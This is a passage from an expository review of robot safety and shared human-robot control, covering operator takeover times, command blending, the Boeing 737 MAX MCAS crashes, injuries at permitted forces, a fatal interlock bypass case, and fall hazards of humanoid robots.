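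Practice also has a large effect. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. But the second takeover came in the same session or repeated the same scenario, so the comparison does not show whether the gain would last for months or help with an unfamiliar fault. It also suggests that many published averages are too short for a first emergency, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition.

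Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so their review cannot show how much time keeping a hand there saves. In the stop-button experiments, people took about a third of a second longer when their hand was away from the button. But a person with a hand on the controls may still be inattentive. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover.

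Zhang and colleagues' statistical model can estimate the combined effect of several improvements. In an urgent situation, a driver who is looking at a handheld device and receives only a visual alert would take about 3.4 s on average to resume control. If she has to monitor the road, has no other visual task, and receives a sound and a vibration, the estimate falls to about 1.2 s. Part of this difference comes from comparing separate experiments, so the improvements may not account for all of it.

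Nobody has shown that robot operators would respond in these times. Among the invented cases in the discussion of handovers, such an improvement would matter most for the powered wheelchair, which leaves its user 3.3 s to take over. An average user might take over before the kerb only if prepared, and a slow one could be too late even then. The feeding arm leaves only 0.36 s, less than a third of the time even the well-prepared driver would need.

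## Who holds authority during the interval

Until an operator's response reaches the robot, the controller alone determines what the motors do, even if the operator is formally in charge. In the example of a tool moving at 1 m/s, this interval lasted 0.52 s, and the tool travelled 52 cm.

The effect of the operator's response depends on how the system combines her commands with the controller's. With switching, only one party commands at a time, so she has no authority before the switch and full authority after it. With blending, the system mixes the two commands, and neither party has full authority. With limiting, either party may command the robot, but only within fixed bounds. A command filter like the one described earlier can enforce these bounds.

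### How blending dilutes a correction

The usual formula for blending is

*u* = α*u*_human + (1 − α)*u*_robot

where *u* is the command that goes to the motors and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the person's command. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, describe the common way of choosing α. The system estimates the person's goal, and the more confident it is in that estimate, the more weight it gives to its own command.

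Suppose an arm is moving at 0.25 m/s towards a glass 20 cm away. The controller has mistaken the glass for the user's target, and at first she also pushes the joystick towards it. After 0.5 s, when the arm has travelled 12.5 cm, she tries to correct the arm's motion, but the controller continues to command 0.25 m/s forwards. The table shows what the arm does next, ignoring the time it needs to change speed.

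| Weight of the user's command (α) | She pulls the joystick fully back (−0.25 m/s) | She lets go of the joystick (0 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Moves on at 0.10 m/s, hits the glass after 0.75 s | Moves on at 0.175 m/s, hits it after 0.43 s |
| 0.5 | Stops | Moves on at 0.125 m/s, hits it after 0.6 s |
| 0.7 | Backs away at 0.10 m/s | Moves on at 0.075 m/s, hits it after 1 s |
| 1 (full takeover) | Backs away at 0.25 m/s | Stops |

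The operator needs half a second to respond, and by then the arm is 0.3 s from hitting the glass. If her share of the blended command, α, is 0.3, fully reversing the joystick delays the collision by only 0.45 s. When she and the robot can command the same top speed, she can reverse the arm only if α is greater than one half.

Letting go of the joystick is even less effective. In a blended system, this removes only the user's share of the command, whereas releasing an enabling switch stops the robot. A frightened user who drops the joystick would therefore leave the arm moving towards the glass at every setting except full takeover.

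Setting α, the user's weight, according to the controller's confidence makes this worse, because the user has the least weight when the controller is confident but wrong. A designer could raise α whenever the user pulls hard against the assistance, but detecting the pull would take time and lengthen the interval. A stop button that bypasses the blend is a simpler remedy.

Blending positions instead of speeds can limit the effect of a wrong estimate. On the Spot robot that da Silva and colleagues used, assistance starts when the operator aims within 40 cm of the object the system has chosen. It then shifts her commanded position a fifth of the remaining distance towards that object. By their formula, the shift never exceeds 8 cm, and it disappears once she aims elsewhere. If the system has chosen the wrong object, the arm is a few centimetres off, whereas in the example with the glass it would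 keep drifting towards the wrong object.

The same robot also uses switching and limiting. The operator can raise two fingers and close her fist to let the robot finish a grasp by itself. In one of five trials on each of two tasks, the robot misjudged the distance to the object and failed, and the operator recovered by resuming shared control. She had time to do this because a misplaced gripper beside a valve does not need immediate correction.

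Limiting should work whether the operator or the robot is wrong, because the bound applies to both commands. But it protects against a wrong estimate of the target only if it does not depend on that estimate. The robot has to be able to touch its target, so da Silva and colleagues remove the target from the map of obstacles. If a similar system misidentified the glass as the target, it would steer the arm towards the glass and also stop avoiding it.

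### A hand that stops following its operator

A controller sometimes has good reason to override the operator. *Self-Sensing Compliant Anthropomorphic Hand for Speed-Dictated Shared Force Control in Teleoperation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand that takes over from its operator when it touches an object. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that tracks their bare hand, and the robot copies their finger movements. The operator can see the object but not feel it, so they easily squeeze too hard.

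Cables, acting as tendons, pull the robot's fingers closed. Springs in these cables stretch when a finger meets resistance, and sensors in the forearm measure the stretch. Each finger goes through four stages:

1. Before contact, the robot finger follows the operator's finger.
2. When the spring signal rises clearly above its recent average, the controller suspects a contact. The operator still drives the finger.
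3. If the signal rises further and the rise lasts for a minimum time, the controller confirms the contact and stops carrying out her command. It then holds the object lightly if she was closing her hand slowly, and firmly if she was closing it fast.
4. When she opens her hand, the robot at first keeps its grip. It returns control only if she keeps her hand open for a set time, and then moves the finger gradually to match hers.

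Wang and colleagues report the timing for one grasp, in which the controller confirmed contact within 0.17 s of the thumb touching a plastic cup. The operator kept closing her hand, but the robot's fingers stayed where they were and did not crush the cup. Without shared control, the robot crushed the cup with each of the three ways of closing the hand that they tried.

The time saved matters because the fingers move quickly. Even at 30° per second, the fastest speed the researchers counted as slow in a separate test, a finger turns about 5° in 0.17 s and 15° in half a second. An operator who had to see the cup buckle first would crush it before she could react.

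In a larger test, the operators tried to lift a fragile cup and a 220 g water bottle 20 times in each condition. With direct control, they lifted the cup 7 times and crushed it 13 times. With shared control and slow closing, they lifted it 16 times. For the bottle, shared control and fast closing raised successful lifts from 9 to 18. Only two people took part, both from the research team, so the results do not show how well untrained operators would do.

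The delay before the robot hand returns control guards against tracking errors. The controller takes the operator's command from the headset's measurement of her finger positions, which can be wrong because her index finger and the back of her hand often hide her other fingers from the cameras. If the robot obeyed every apparent opening of her hand, it could drop the object even though she hadn't moved.

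### When the hand is wrong

The controller can also select a grip the operator didn't intend. If she closes the robot hand slowly around the bottle, the controller applies a light grip and the bottle tends to slip. She would naturally squeeze harder, but the robot hand no longer follows that command. She has to open her own hand, wait for the robot to let go, and grasp again more quickly, which drops the bottle if it is already in the air.

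Wang and colleagues tested how well the hand can tell slow from fast closing, using a motor instead of an operator to close one finger on eight materials. A single threshold classified 95 per cent of 240 contacts correctly, and 11 of the 12 errors were fast closures classified as slow. The researchers call this the conservative direction, which is true when the hand is gripping a cup or a person's finger, but a light grip is dangerous when the hand is holding a full bottle over someone's foot.

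A false contact would have a similar effect. In the tests with the cup and bottle, a contact on any one of six sensors transferred the whole hand to the controller, so one faulty sensor could stop every finger from closing. In another task, the controller took over only the middle, ring and little fingers, which held a sponge while the operator used the robot's thumb and index finger to write with a pen. A false contact on one of those three fingers would leave the operator in control of the thumb and index finger.

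The delayed release would matter most if the hand had caught someone's finger. The operator would open her hand at once, but the robot would keep gripping until it classified the opening as deliberate. Wang and colleagues do not state how long that takes. The estimated forces were only about 0.5 N per finger for the light grip and 1 N for the firm one, and higher at the thumb. A short delay would probably do no harm at those forces, but the same delay could injure someone if the hand were strong enough to lift a toolbox.

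### Calculating when to switch

Designers usually set the rules for switching by trial and error. Banik and Hovakimyan instead calculate when the benefits of changing control outweigh the drawbacks. Their 2025 model covers a person and an automatic controller that share one objective, with only one of them in control at any time. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) develops the model further.

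The model divides time into steps and adds up two kinds of penalty. The first depends on the quality of control, measured by things such as distance from the target and energy used, and may differ between the person and the controller. The second applies to each attempt to change who has control, and represents things such as the person's mental effort. The best plan minimises the total over the whole task.

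When the person is in control, the controller can take over only if she agrees. When the controller is in control, she can override it without its consent, but the model assumes that she succeeds only with probability *p* in each step. If the controller also requests the change, it always succeeds. With a fixed charge *h* for the person and *a* for the controller, overriding without the controller's agreement can be part of the best plan only if

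*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*)

In the 2026 example, *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, so *p* must be at least 0.6. If a person intervenes less reliably than that, the designer should alert her or make intervening easier rather than count on her override. This advice is useful because many safety planners assume that *p* is 1.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that descends to a set height within 3 s. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the calculated plan cost 40.5 units. Leaving the simulated person in control throughout cost 43.2, and leaving the automatic controller in control cost 45.6. A simple rule that called in the person whenever the error was large did worst, at 55.3. The calculated plan therefore saved 6 and 11 per cent compared with the two fixed arrangements. (The paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match these costs.)

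Neither model includes the time a person needs to respond. The 2025 paper leaves delays to later experiments, and the 2026 paper still represents the person by a probability. In the drone example, each step lasts 0.1 s and *p* is 0.7 in 13 of the 30 steps. In those steps, a simulated person who decides to override has a 70 per cent chance of taking control within 0.1 s, which is faster than a real person can press a button in response to a light. Even at the lowest value, *p* = 0.3, the simulated person would take over after a third of a second on average.

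A constant probability of takeover also differs from a reaction delay. If *p* is 0.3 in every step, the person may take over at once or only after a second or more. A real operator almost never responds in the first 0.1 s, but is much more likely to have responded after half a second. The model could represent this by making *p* depend on the number of steps since the fault began. It would then probably rely less on the person when danger is close.

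Minimising an average penalty is also a safety problem, because a rare collision adds little to the average over 1,000 runs unless the designer gives it a very large penalty. In the 2026 model, both parties also have the correct penalties and act to reduce them. An arm moving towards the wrong glass has the wrong penalties, so it would not offer to hand over control when the user needs it to.

These models suit decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as who should steer a delivery robot through a crowded hall. They need measured response times and tests with real people before anyone uses them for fast actuators. The 2026 simulation used a mathematical controller in place of the person, and Banik and Hovakimyan chose the values of *p* by hand.

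### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when a local controller acts on a false reading and its designers rely on people to correct it. Although the crashes involved aircraft rather than robots, flight recorders documented how the crews and the controller interacted in unusual detail.

The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by changing the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it.

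Formally, the pilots were always in charge. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), they could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabiliser at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle 5 s after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To prevent this, they could disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches or extend the flaps.

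Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and act immediately to correct it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The final report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), examines this assumption in a separate section.

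The recorders showed something quite different on three flights:

| Flight | First automatic movement | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the same aircraft's previous flight | 10 s | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | 10 s | Countered each movement, but the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 people died |
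| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | 9 s | Partly countered the first movement, later used the cutout switches but apparently reversed them | Crashed, 157 people died |

On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used the trim switches about 12 s after the automatic movement began and about 3 s after it ended. He may have responded earlier by pulling on the control column, which pilots can also use to resist a dive. The Indonesian investigators, in findings reproduced by AirInsight, call the Lion Air crew's slower use of the switches understandable because the crew had first responded with the column. A response time measured at one control may therefore miss an earlier response at another.

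As well as the moving stabiliser, the crews faced several warnings at once. The false sensor reading made the captain's control column shake as if the aircraft were about to stall, and the instruments displayed warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had exposed pilots only to the stabiliser's movement and its effects, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect the pilots' response. On the Lion Air aircraft, a software error also prevented a warning light from showing that the two sensors disagreed.

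### A larger limit and a repeated action

During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority. *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a forum page that reproduces a Seattle Times article on the Indonesian report, says the permitted stabiliser movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB, Boeing revised the function for low speeds in March 2016. Boeing then reassessed the hazard and kept its classification as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

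Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing considered an activation of only three seconds, which moves the stabiliser by up to 0.81 degrees, or 0.27 degrees per second. At this speed, the stabiliser takes about 9.3 s to move 2.5 degrees, the larger limit, which is close to the 9 and 10 s on the recorders.

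With the smaller limit of 0.6 degrees, a movement would have ended after about 2.2 s, before even the pilots in Boeing's assessment were expected to respond, so the pilots' response time would not have affected the size of a single movement. With the larger limit, a crew that responded after three seconds faced a movement of 0.81 degrees, and a crew that responded after ten seconds faced one of 2.5 degrees.

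The investigators' accounts differ on what Boeing tested. Boeing told NTSB that its simulator tests included an unwanted movement up to the maximum. The Indonesian report, as AirInsight reproduces it, says the tests never included a movement that reached 2.5 degrees. Either way, Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading together with all the other warnings it would cause.

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each MCAS activation, not to the total movement. Each time the pilots used the trim switches, MCAS could activate again 5 s later and move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots restore only 2, the stabiliser is 2 degrees too far nose-down after four rounds. On Lion Air 610, the pilots repeatedly regained authority and lost it again as MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, or about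 once every 18 s.

Disconnecting the motor stopped the automatic movements but did not undo them. The cutout switches also disabled the electric trim that the pilots used for their own corrections. After the Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, the aircraft was still out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 s before the crash, the recorder showed two brief nose-up commands from the crew, which suggests they had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

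Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes three changes, none of which requires pilots to respond faster. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only if they agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome its largest movement by pulling on the column.

### Limits and automatic actions

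MCAS was local, fast and independent of the pilots' reactions, like the protections that supporters of local limits recommend for robots, but it was an automatic action rather than a limit. A limit removes a capability, for example by preventing an arm from exceeding 0.1 m/s. An automatic action moves something when a sensor reports a certain condition, so the action itself can be the hazard if the sensor is wrong.

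One way to distinguish automatic functions is by what they could make the machine do if its sensors gave the worst possible readings. A speed limit could slow the arm needlessly, or fail to slow it when it should, but it could not start a movement. MCAS could move the stabiliser when only a sensor was faulty. A reflex that pulls an arm back after contact and the F-16's ground-collision recovery are also automatic actions. Both can prevent injuries, but a false trigger makes them move the machine.

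Authority over a stop can belong to either the robot or the operator, depending on what stopping involves. A fixed arm that holds nothing only has to stop moving, but a standing humanoid has to keep actively balancing after it stops.

Wang and colleagues' hand both restricts the operator and acts automatically. After contact, the operator can no longer close the hand further, but the controller moves the finger until the spring reaches the chosen tension. If the spring sensor then failed and read too low, the controller would keep closing the finger under the published control rule, and the operator could not open it until the delay had passed. The researchers do not report such a failure. A designer could guard against it by limiting how far the motor can turn after contact, whatever the sensor reads.

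An automatic action is easier to justify if its total effect stays small enough for the slowest likely user to correct. Suppose a feeding arm has a function that moves the cup up to 2 cm towards the user's mouth when a camera detects that it is off target. If the 2 cm limit applies to the whole meal, a faulty camera can cause only a small error. If the limit resets every 5 s, the function could move the cup 24 cm in a minute, and the user would have to keep pushing it back.

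## What local limits miss and what they cost

The arm in the earlier example pours hot tea in the wrong place without exceeding its force or speed limits. If the tea is at 70 °C and lands in the user's lap, it can burn her deeply in about a second.

### Injuries at permitted forces

The force and pressure limits come from brief pushes on healthy adults, so they do not cover harm that builds up slowly. Textbooks often give 32 mmHg, or about 0.4 N/cm², as the pressure at which small blood vessels in the skin begin to close. An exoskeleton cuff that presses on a leg with 1 N/cm² exceeds that pressure, but it is too gentle to hurt and far below the 120 N/cm² that ISO/TS 15066 allows on a clamped chest. A wearer with no feeling in that leg may still develop a pressure sore if the cuff stays on for hours.

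Sharp and narrow objects do harm quickly. For these, the designer replaces the force limit in the speed formula with the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. *Safe physical HRI* does this calculation for a KUKA LBR iiwa, a light industrial arm, hitting a chest that is free to recoil. The first row of the table gives that result, and the other rows apply the same calculation to invented loads and tools.

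| What hits the chest | Load | Contact area | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper | none | 1 cm² | 0.50 m/s |
| The same gripper, carrying a part | 7 kg | 1 cm² | 0.42 m/s |
| Edge of a thin metal sheet | negligible | 0.3 cm² | 0.15 m/s |
| Tip of a screwdriver | negligible | 0.02 cm² | 0.01 m/s |

Replacing the gripper with a screwdriver cuts the permitted speed to one fiftieth, even though the robot and its program are the same. The last two rows are rough estimates, because the pressure limits are meant for blunt contacts of at least 1 cm².

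To find out what happens below that size, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped metal wedges, corners and thin sheets onto pig toes and chicken drumsticks as stand-ins for human hands. The corner cut chicken skin at an average of 78 N, well below the 140 N that the specification permits on a clamped hand. It cut pig skin at an average of 496 N, but the standard deviation was 391 N, so some cuts must have happened at much lower forces. Human skin on the back of the hand is thicker than chicken skin, and slaughterhouses heat pig skin, which toughens it, so the force that would cut a living hand is still unknown.

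The same researchers then had a robot arm push a screwdriver and the edge of an electronics board into pig toes held against a wall. The screwdriver, at 0.1 m/s, left marks in 8 of 16 contacts with the bone, and the board, at 0.2 m/s, left marks in all 13. Neither broke the skin. This is encouraging, but dead tissue does not bruise, and the arm's posture gave it an effective mass of less than 2 kg. In the linear-spring model, the 12 kg arm from the earlier examples would hit as hard with the screwdriver at about a third of the speed.

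Impact force also depends on where the collision happens. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) found in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* that impact forces varied by more than 100 per cent across a robot's workspace and were highest low down and close to the base. An installer who measures the force at only one convenient spot may therefore approve a speed that is too high elsewhere.

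### Wrong settings, failed sensors and bypassed guards

All of this assumes that the limits are based on correct information. Suppose the 12 kg arm carries 7 kg instead of the 2 kg in its settings. Its effective mass is then 17 kg, and at the speed its controller permits, it would hit a clamped hand with about 167 N instead of 140 N. The arm would also need more room to stop than the controller allows.

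Comparing two sensor channels does not help if both are wrong in the same way. If both sensors measure a joint's position on the motor side of the gearbox and the gearbox breaks, their readings still match while the arm falls.

An attacker can also make false readings look consistent. In 2017, researchers from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro took control of an industrial robot and showed that an intruder could alter its calibration and make the operator's screen display a false state. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety software against corruption, but there is little research on the subject for the newest machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

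People inside a plant can switch off protection too. An interlock stops a machine when someone opens its guard, and maintenance staff sometimes bypass the interlock to work on the machine with the power on. A lawsuit over a death at a Stellantis engine plant in Dundee, Michigan, alleges such a bypass.

WDIV's *Employee dies after workplace accident at Stellantis plant in Monroe County* (2025) reports, citing the sheriff, that a machine on the assembly line fatally injured a worker shortly before 1:30 a.m. on 7 April 2025. The plant reported the death to MIOSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, relays a later Detroit News report on court papers. According to that report, the worker, Ronald Adams, was repairing an engine-parts washer that a robot arm loaded and unloaded. Two colleagues went on a break, and one returned a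 few minutes later to find him pinned between the arm and a conveyor.

Adams's widow alleges in a lawsuit that someone had used a special key to electronically bypass the washing machine's safety mechanism, which let him work on the machine while the robot was not in a safe mode. She also alleges that the plant lacked proper guards and safe procedures. The family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key. Fives Cinetic, which supplied the machine, says the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. Two days before the death, a worker had reported that the robot system moved while in trial mode.

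A judge has refused to dismiss the case, but that does not settle whether the allegations are true. MIOSHA's investigation was still open in August 2026, according to Novosti. A month earlier, *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026) had criticised the agency's silence. The article is from the World Socialist Web Site, a political news site that has run its own inquiry.

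Whatever caused this death, bypassing an interlock is especially dangerous around a fenced robot, which may have no limit on contact force because the fence is supposed to keep people out. If the bypassed interlock signals that the gate is closed, the robot can run at full speed and strength beside someone inside. Lockout does not rely on that signal. Before entering, workers cut the machine's power and each puts a personal padlock on the switch, so nobody can turn it on until every padlock is off.

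### Machines that cannot simply stop

Many local limits stop the robot when they are violated, which can create risks of its own, as Gill-Lakhowal points out. If a gripper loses power and drops a 5 kg part from 1 m, the part lands with 49 J, more than four times the energy of the 12 kg arm at 1.35 m/s. A spring that keeps the gripper closed without power would prevent the drop.

A surgical instrument is harder to make safe. If a robot arm freezes while its instrument is inside a breathing patient, the tissue keeps moving against a rigid tool. The arm may have to stay powered so that it can yield to the tissue or withdraw the instrument along its entry path.

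Humanoids need power to stay upright, and they are getting heavier. Some models now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in 2026. In the report, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Simple mechanics supports this warning, since a rigid 80 kg column 1.7 m tall releases about 670 J as it topples, and its top hits the ground at about 7 m/s.

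Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no serious injuries. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) analyses 126 recorded events between people and humanoids. The largest group, with 18 events, is falls onto a person. The counts do not give an injury rate, because they are not related to hours of operation, but they suggest that a safety plan for humanoids has to treat falling as an ordinary hazard.

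*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the term "fail-passive gap" for the problem that cutting a humanoid's power does not make it safe. For a conventional emergency stop that ends in two power switches, the paper cites a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers have no such figure for the software that keeps a humanoid upright.

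In their paper, Siemens researchers tested what a Unitree G1 did when it lost contact with its safety controller. They interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s. Twelve trials, like the 12 rounds of the switch-operating test, are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in five.

The robot also stops slowly by the standards of fixed arms when a person enters the cell. The researchers allow 1.1 s from the moment someone breaks the light curtain until the robot stands still. In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m, more than the width of the 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. Faster electronics would hardly help, because the robot's own movement takes up to 1.0 s of the 1.1 s. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put that foot down in a suitable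 place, and braking too hard can make it fall.

### Deciding whether to stop or fall

Two research groups have tried to predict whether a humanoid can stop from its current state. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a safe-stoppable envelope as the set of states from which a given stop program can reliably bring the robot to a stable posture. The robot has to stay inside this envelope all the time because someone could press the stop button at any moment. It therefore has to give up any movement it could not safely interrupt, such as a fast run.

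*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that estimates, when the stop command arrives, whether the robot can still stop upright. If not, the system switches to a program for a controlled fall, because trying to stop upright in mid-air or during a sharp turn can end worse than falling. In simulation, a G1 stopped successfully from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements that it had not trained on. It failed from about 6,500, and real floors, loads and worn joints could cause more failures.

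A robot programmed to fall forwards to protect its hardware could land on the person whose approach caused the stop, so the fall program would also have to account for where people are.

### ISO 25785-1

No published ISO standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, the driverless truck standard excludes balancing machines, and the service robot standard does not cover factories.

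ISO approved work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the American trade group A3 told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that they aimed to publish it around May 2028. She called that schedule fast for a standard. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage, in which the committee reviews a first full text.

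The draft applies to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels it has. According to ISO's summary, it does not cover the hazards of dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. It also excludes robots in places open to the public, so it would not have applied to the dancing robot in the restaurant.

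The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a remote operator steers entirely by joystick would fall outside it, but a shared-control humanoid that corrects the operator's steering by itself would presumably be covered. A second part, on how to integrate these robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

### Sitting down and collapsing

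Manufacturers are already acting ahead of the standard. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Agility Robotics gave Digit an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. The company concedes in *Built for the Real World* that this was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. It has so far deployed all its humanoids behind physical barriers.

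Its new model, Digit 5, is meant to work without them. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* the company's claim that the robot detects people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. Sitting helps because it leaves the robot less height to fall, but it takes time. If the robot needs 2 s to sit (an assumed value), a person can walk 3.2 m towards it in that time, so it has to detect her from further away than that, including around corners and behind shelves.

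The German company Neura Robotics takes a different approach with its 80 kg humanoid. Its founder told the Wall Street Journal that a robot with a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, would first try to regain its balance and, if that failed, collapse onto itself like an imploding building. This would keep most of the robot within its footprint, whereas a toppling robot can hit people as far away as it is tall. A person kneeling at its feet would still be in danger, and a faulty knee could prevent the robot from folding as planned.

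These descriptions come from the makers, and Agility's include a promotional video. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either design. A wheeled robot with its battery and electronics low down avoids much of the problem because it stays upright without power, but it cannot climb stairs.

### What the limits cost in speed

Limiting a robot's speed also slows its work. The iiwa in *Safe physical HRI* could move at up to 1 m/s when no one was near and at 0.42 m/s when it might touch someone, so a long movement at constant speed takes about 2.4 times as long at the lower speed. The time lost over a shift depends on how often people come close and what the robot does when they do.

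The next table gives an invented example. Working alone, the robot takes 10 s per part, spending 6 s moving at 1 m/s and 4 s gripping and releasing.

| What the robot does | Average time per part if someone is near 20% of the time | If someone is near 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves at 0.42 m/s | 18.3 s | 18.3 s |
| Stops while someone is near | 12.5 s | 25.0 s |
| Slows to 0.42 m/s while someone is near | 11.0 s | 13.7 s |

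Stopping loses less time than constant slow movement if people rarely come close, but more once they are near about 45 per cent of the time. Slowing down only when someone approaches loses the least time in both columns. The paper's experiment gave a similar ranking. A robot arm repeated a mock task 20 times under each set of rules while a person reached in to replace an object. Of the arrangements meant for sharing a workspace, the two that did best measured the distance between individual body parts and robot parts, and slowed the arm before stopping it.

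Safety stops also make the robot's timing irregular, and *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) names them as a major source of uncertainty in cycle times. On an assembly line, a station that usually takes 10 s but sometimes takes 30 s can hold up every station after it.

Some of these stops are needless. If a camera checks for people ten times a second and wrongly reports a person in one of every 100,000 images, the robot stops when nobody is there about once every 2.8 hours. Requiring three detections in a row almost eliminates these stops, provided the errors are independent, but it delays the robot's reaction by 0.2 s. In that time, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s come 52 cm closer. Frequent false stops can also be a safety problem, because they give staff a reason to bypass the sensor.

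### Can better sensing recover the speed?

Supporters of local limits reply that many of these losses come from crude sensors. A system that measures only a person's distance from the iiwa's base must assume the arm might be stretched towards her, so it stops the arm when she is 1.97 m away. A system that tracks the arm can wait until she is 1.17 m from a moving part. Neither distance includes the extra allowance for body size. Someone standing 1.5 m from the base would stop the robot under the first rule, but not under the second if the arm was pointing away from her.

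Research systems calculate the regions the robot and the person could reach in the next moments and stop the robot only if those regions might meet. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that such methods let a robot continue with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as the system measures the person's position continuously.

Better sensing can also avoid needless stops after contact. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) covered a UR10e with a skin that detects where it is touched. Such a robot normally uses the same threshold everywhere and stops even when a collision is harmless. Their controller estimates the force from the effective mass of the part that was hit, and stops only if the force could exceed the limit. In a mock pick-and-place task, this raised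 productivity by more than 45 per cent. If productivity means parts per hour, each part took more than 45 per cent longer with the standard method.

This evidence is independent of any robot maker, but it is not yet broad. Matej Hoffmann of the Czech Technical University is an author of this study, the collision-force study by Svarny and colleagues, and the iiwa experiment. All three used laboratory set-ups, and the depth camera in the iiwa experiment was not a certified safety device.

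Mantis Robotics says in a press release, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), that its arm detects nearby objects, moves at up to 10 m/s and needs no fence. The certificate, issued by the testing company SGS, supports the reliability of the arm's safety functions, but not the company's claim that the arm ends the conflict between speed and safety. If the arm took 0.1 s to react (an illustrative value), at 10 m/s it would travel 1 m before it began to brake, which is more than its 0.9 m reach. It must therefore move much more slowly when a person is close, and the company gives no independent measurement of how much work it does in a busy workspace.

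### What is left for people

Even a robot with excellent limits needs people for jobs that take longer than a reflex, such as noticing harm that develops slowly or that no designer expected. For example, the skin under a cuff may redden. A carer can find this by checking the skin at set times and asking the user how she feels, but has to rely on the skin checks if the user can't feel the spot or can't speak.

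People also have to free anyone the robot has trapped. At the Dundee plant, Adams's colleagues called an electrician to lift the arm off him. A medical examiner later found that he had died of crushing injuries and traumatic asphyxia, in which pressure on the body prevents breathing. Delay is dangerous in such a case, so people who work near a robot should know how to move it themselves. They also need to practise, because someone has to support an unpowered arm before its brakes are released, or its full weight can drop onto the person underneath. A user of an assistive arm may be unable to free herself, so she needs a helper within call.

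The operator's remaining job is to decide when the robot may move again. Six of the 126 events in *Toward Machine Risk Perception* were mishaps during a stop or restart. After a stop in the Siemens cell, the robot stays still until an operator clears the light curtain or releases the emergency stop, and then confirms the restart on a control panel. Before confirming, the operator has to find out why the robot stopped, whether it still holds its load securely, and whether anyone is within its reach. If she can't see the whole cell from the panel, she has to walk around it first.
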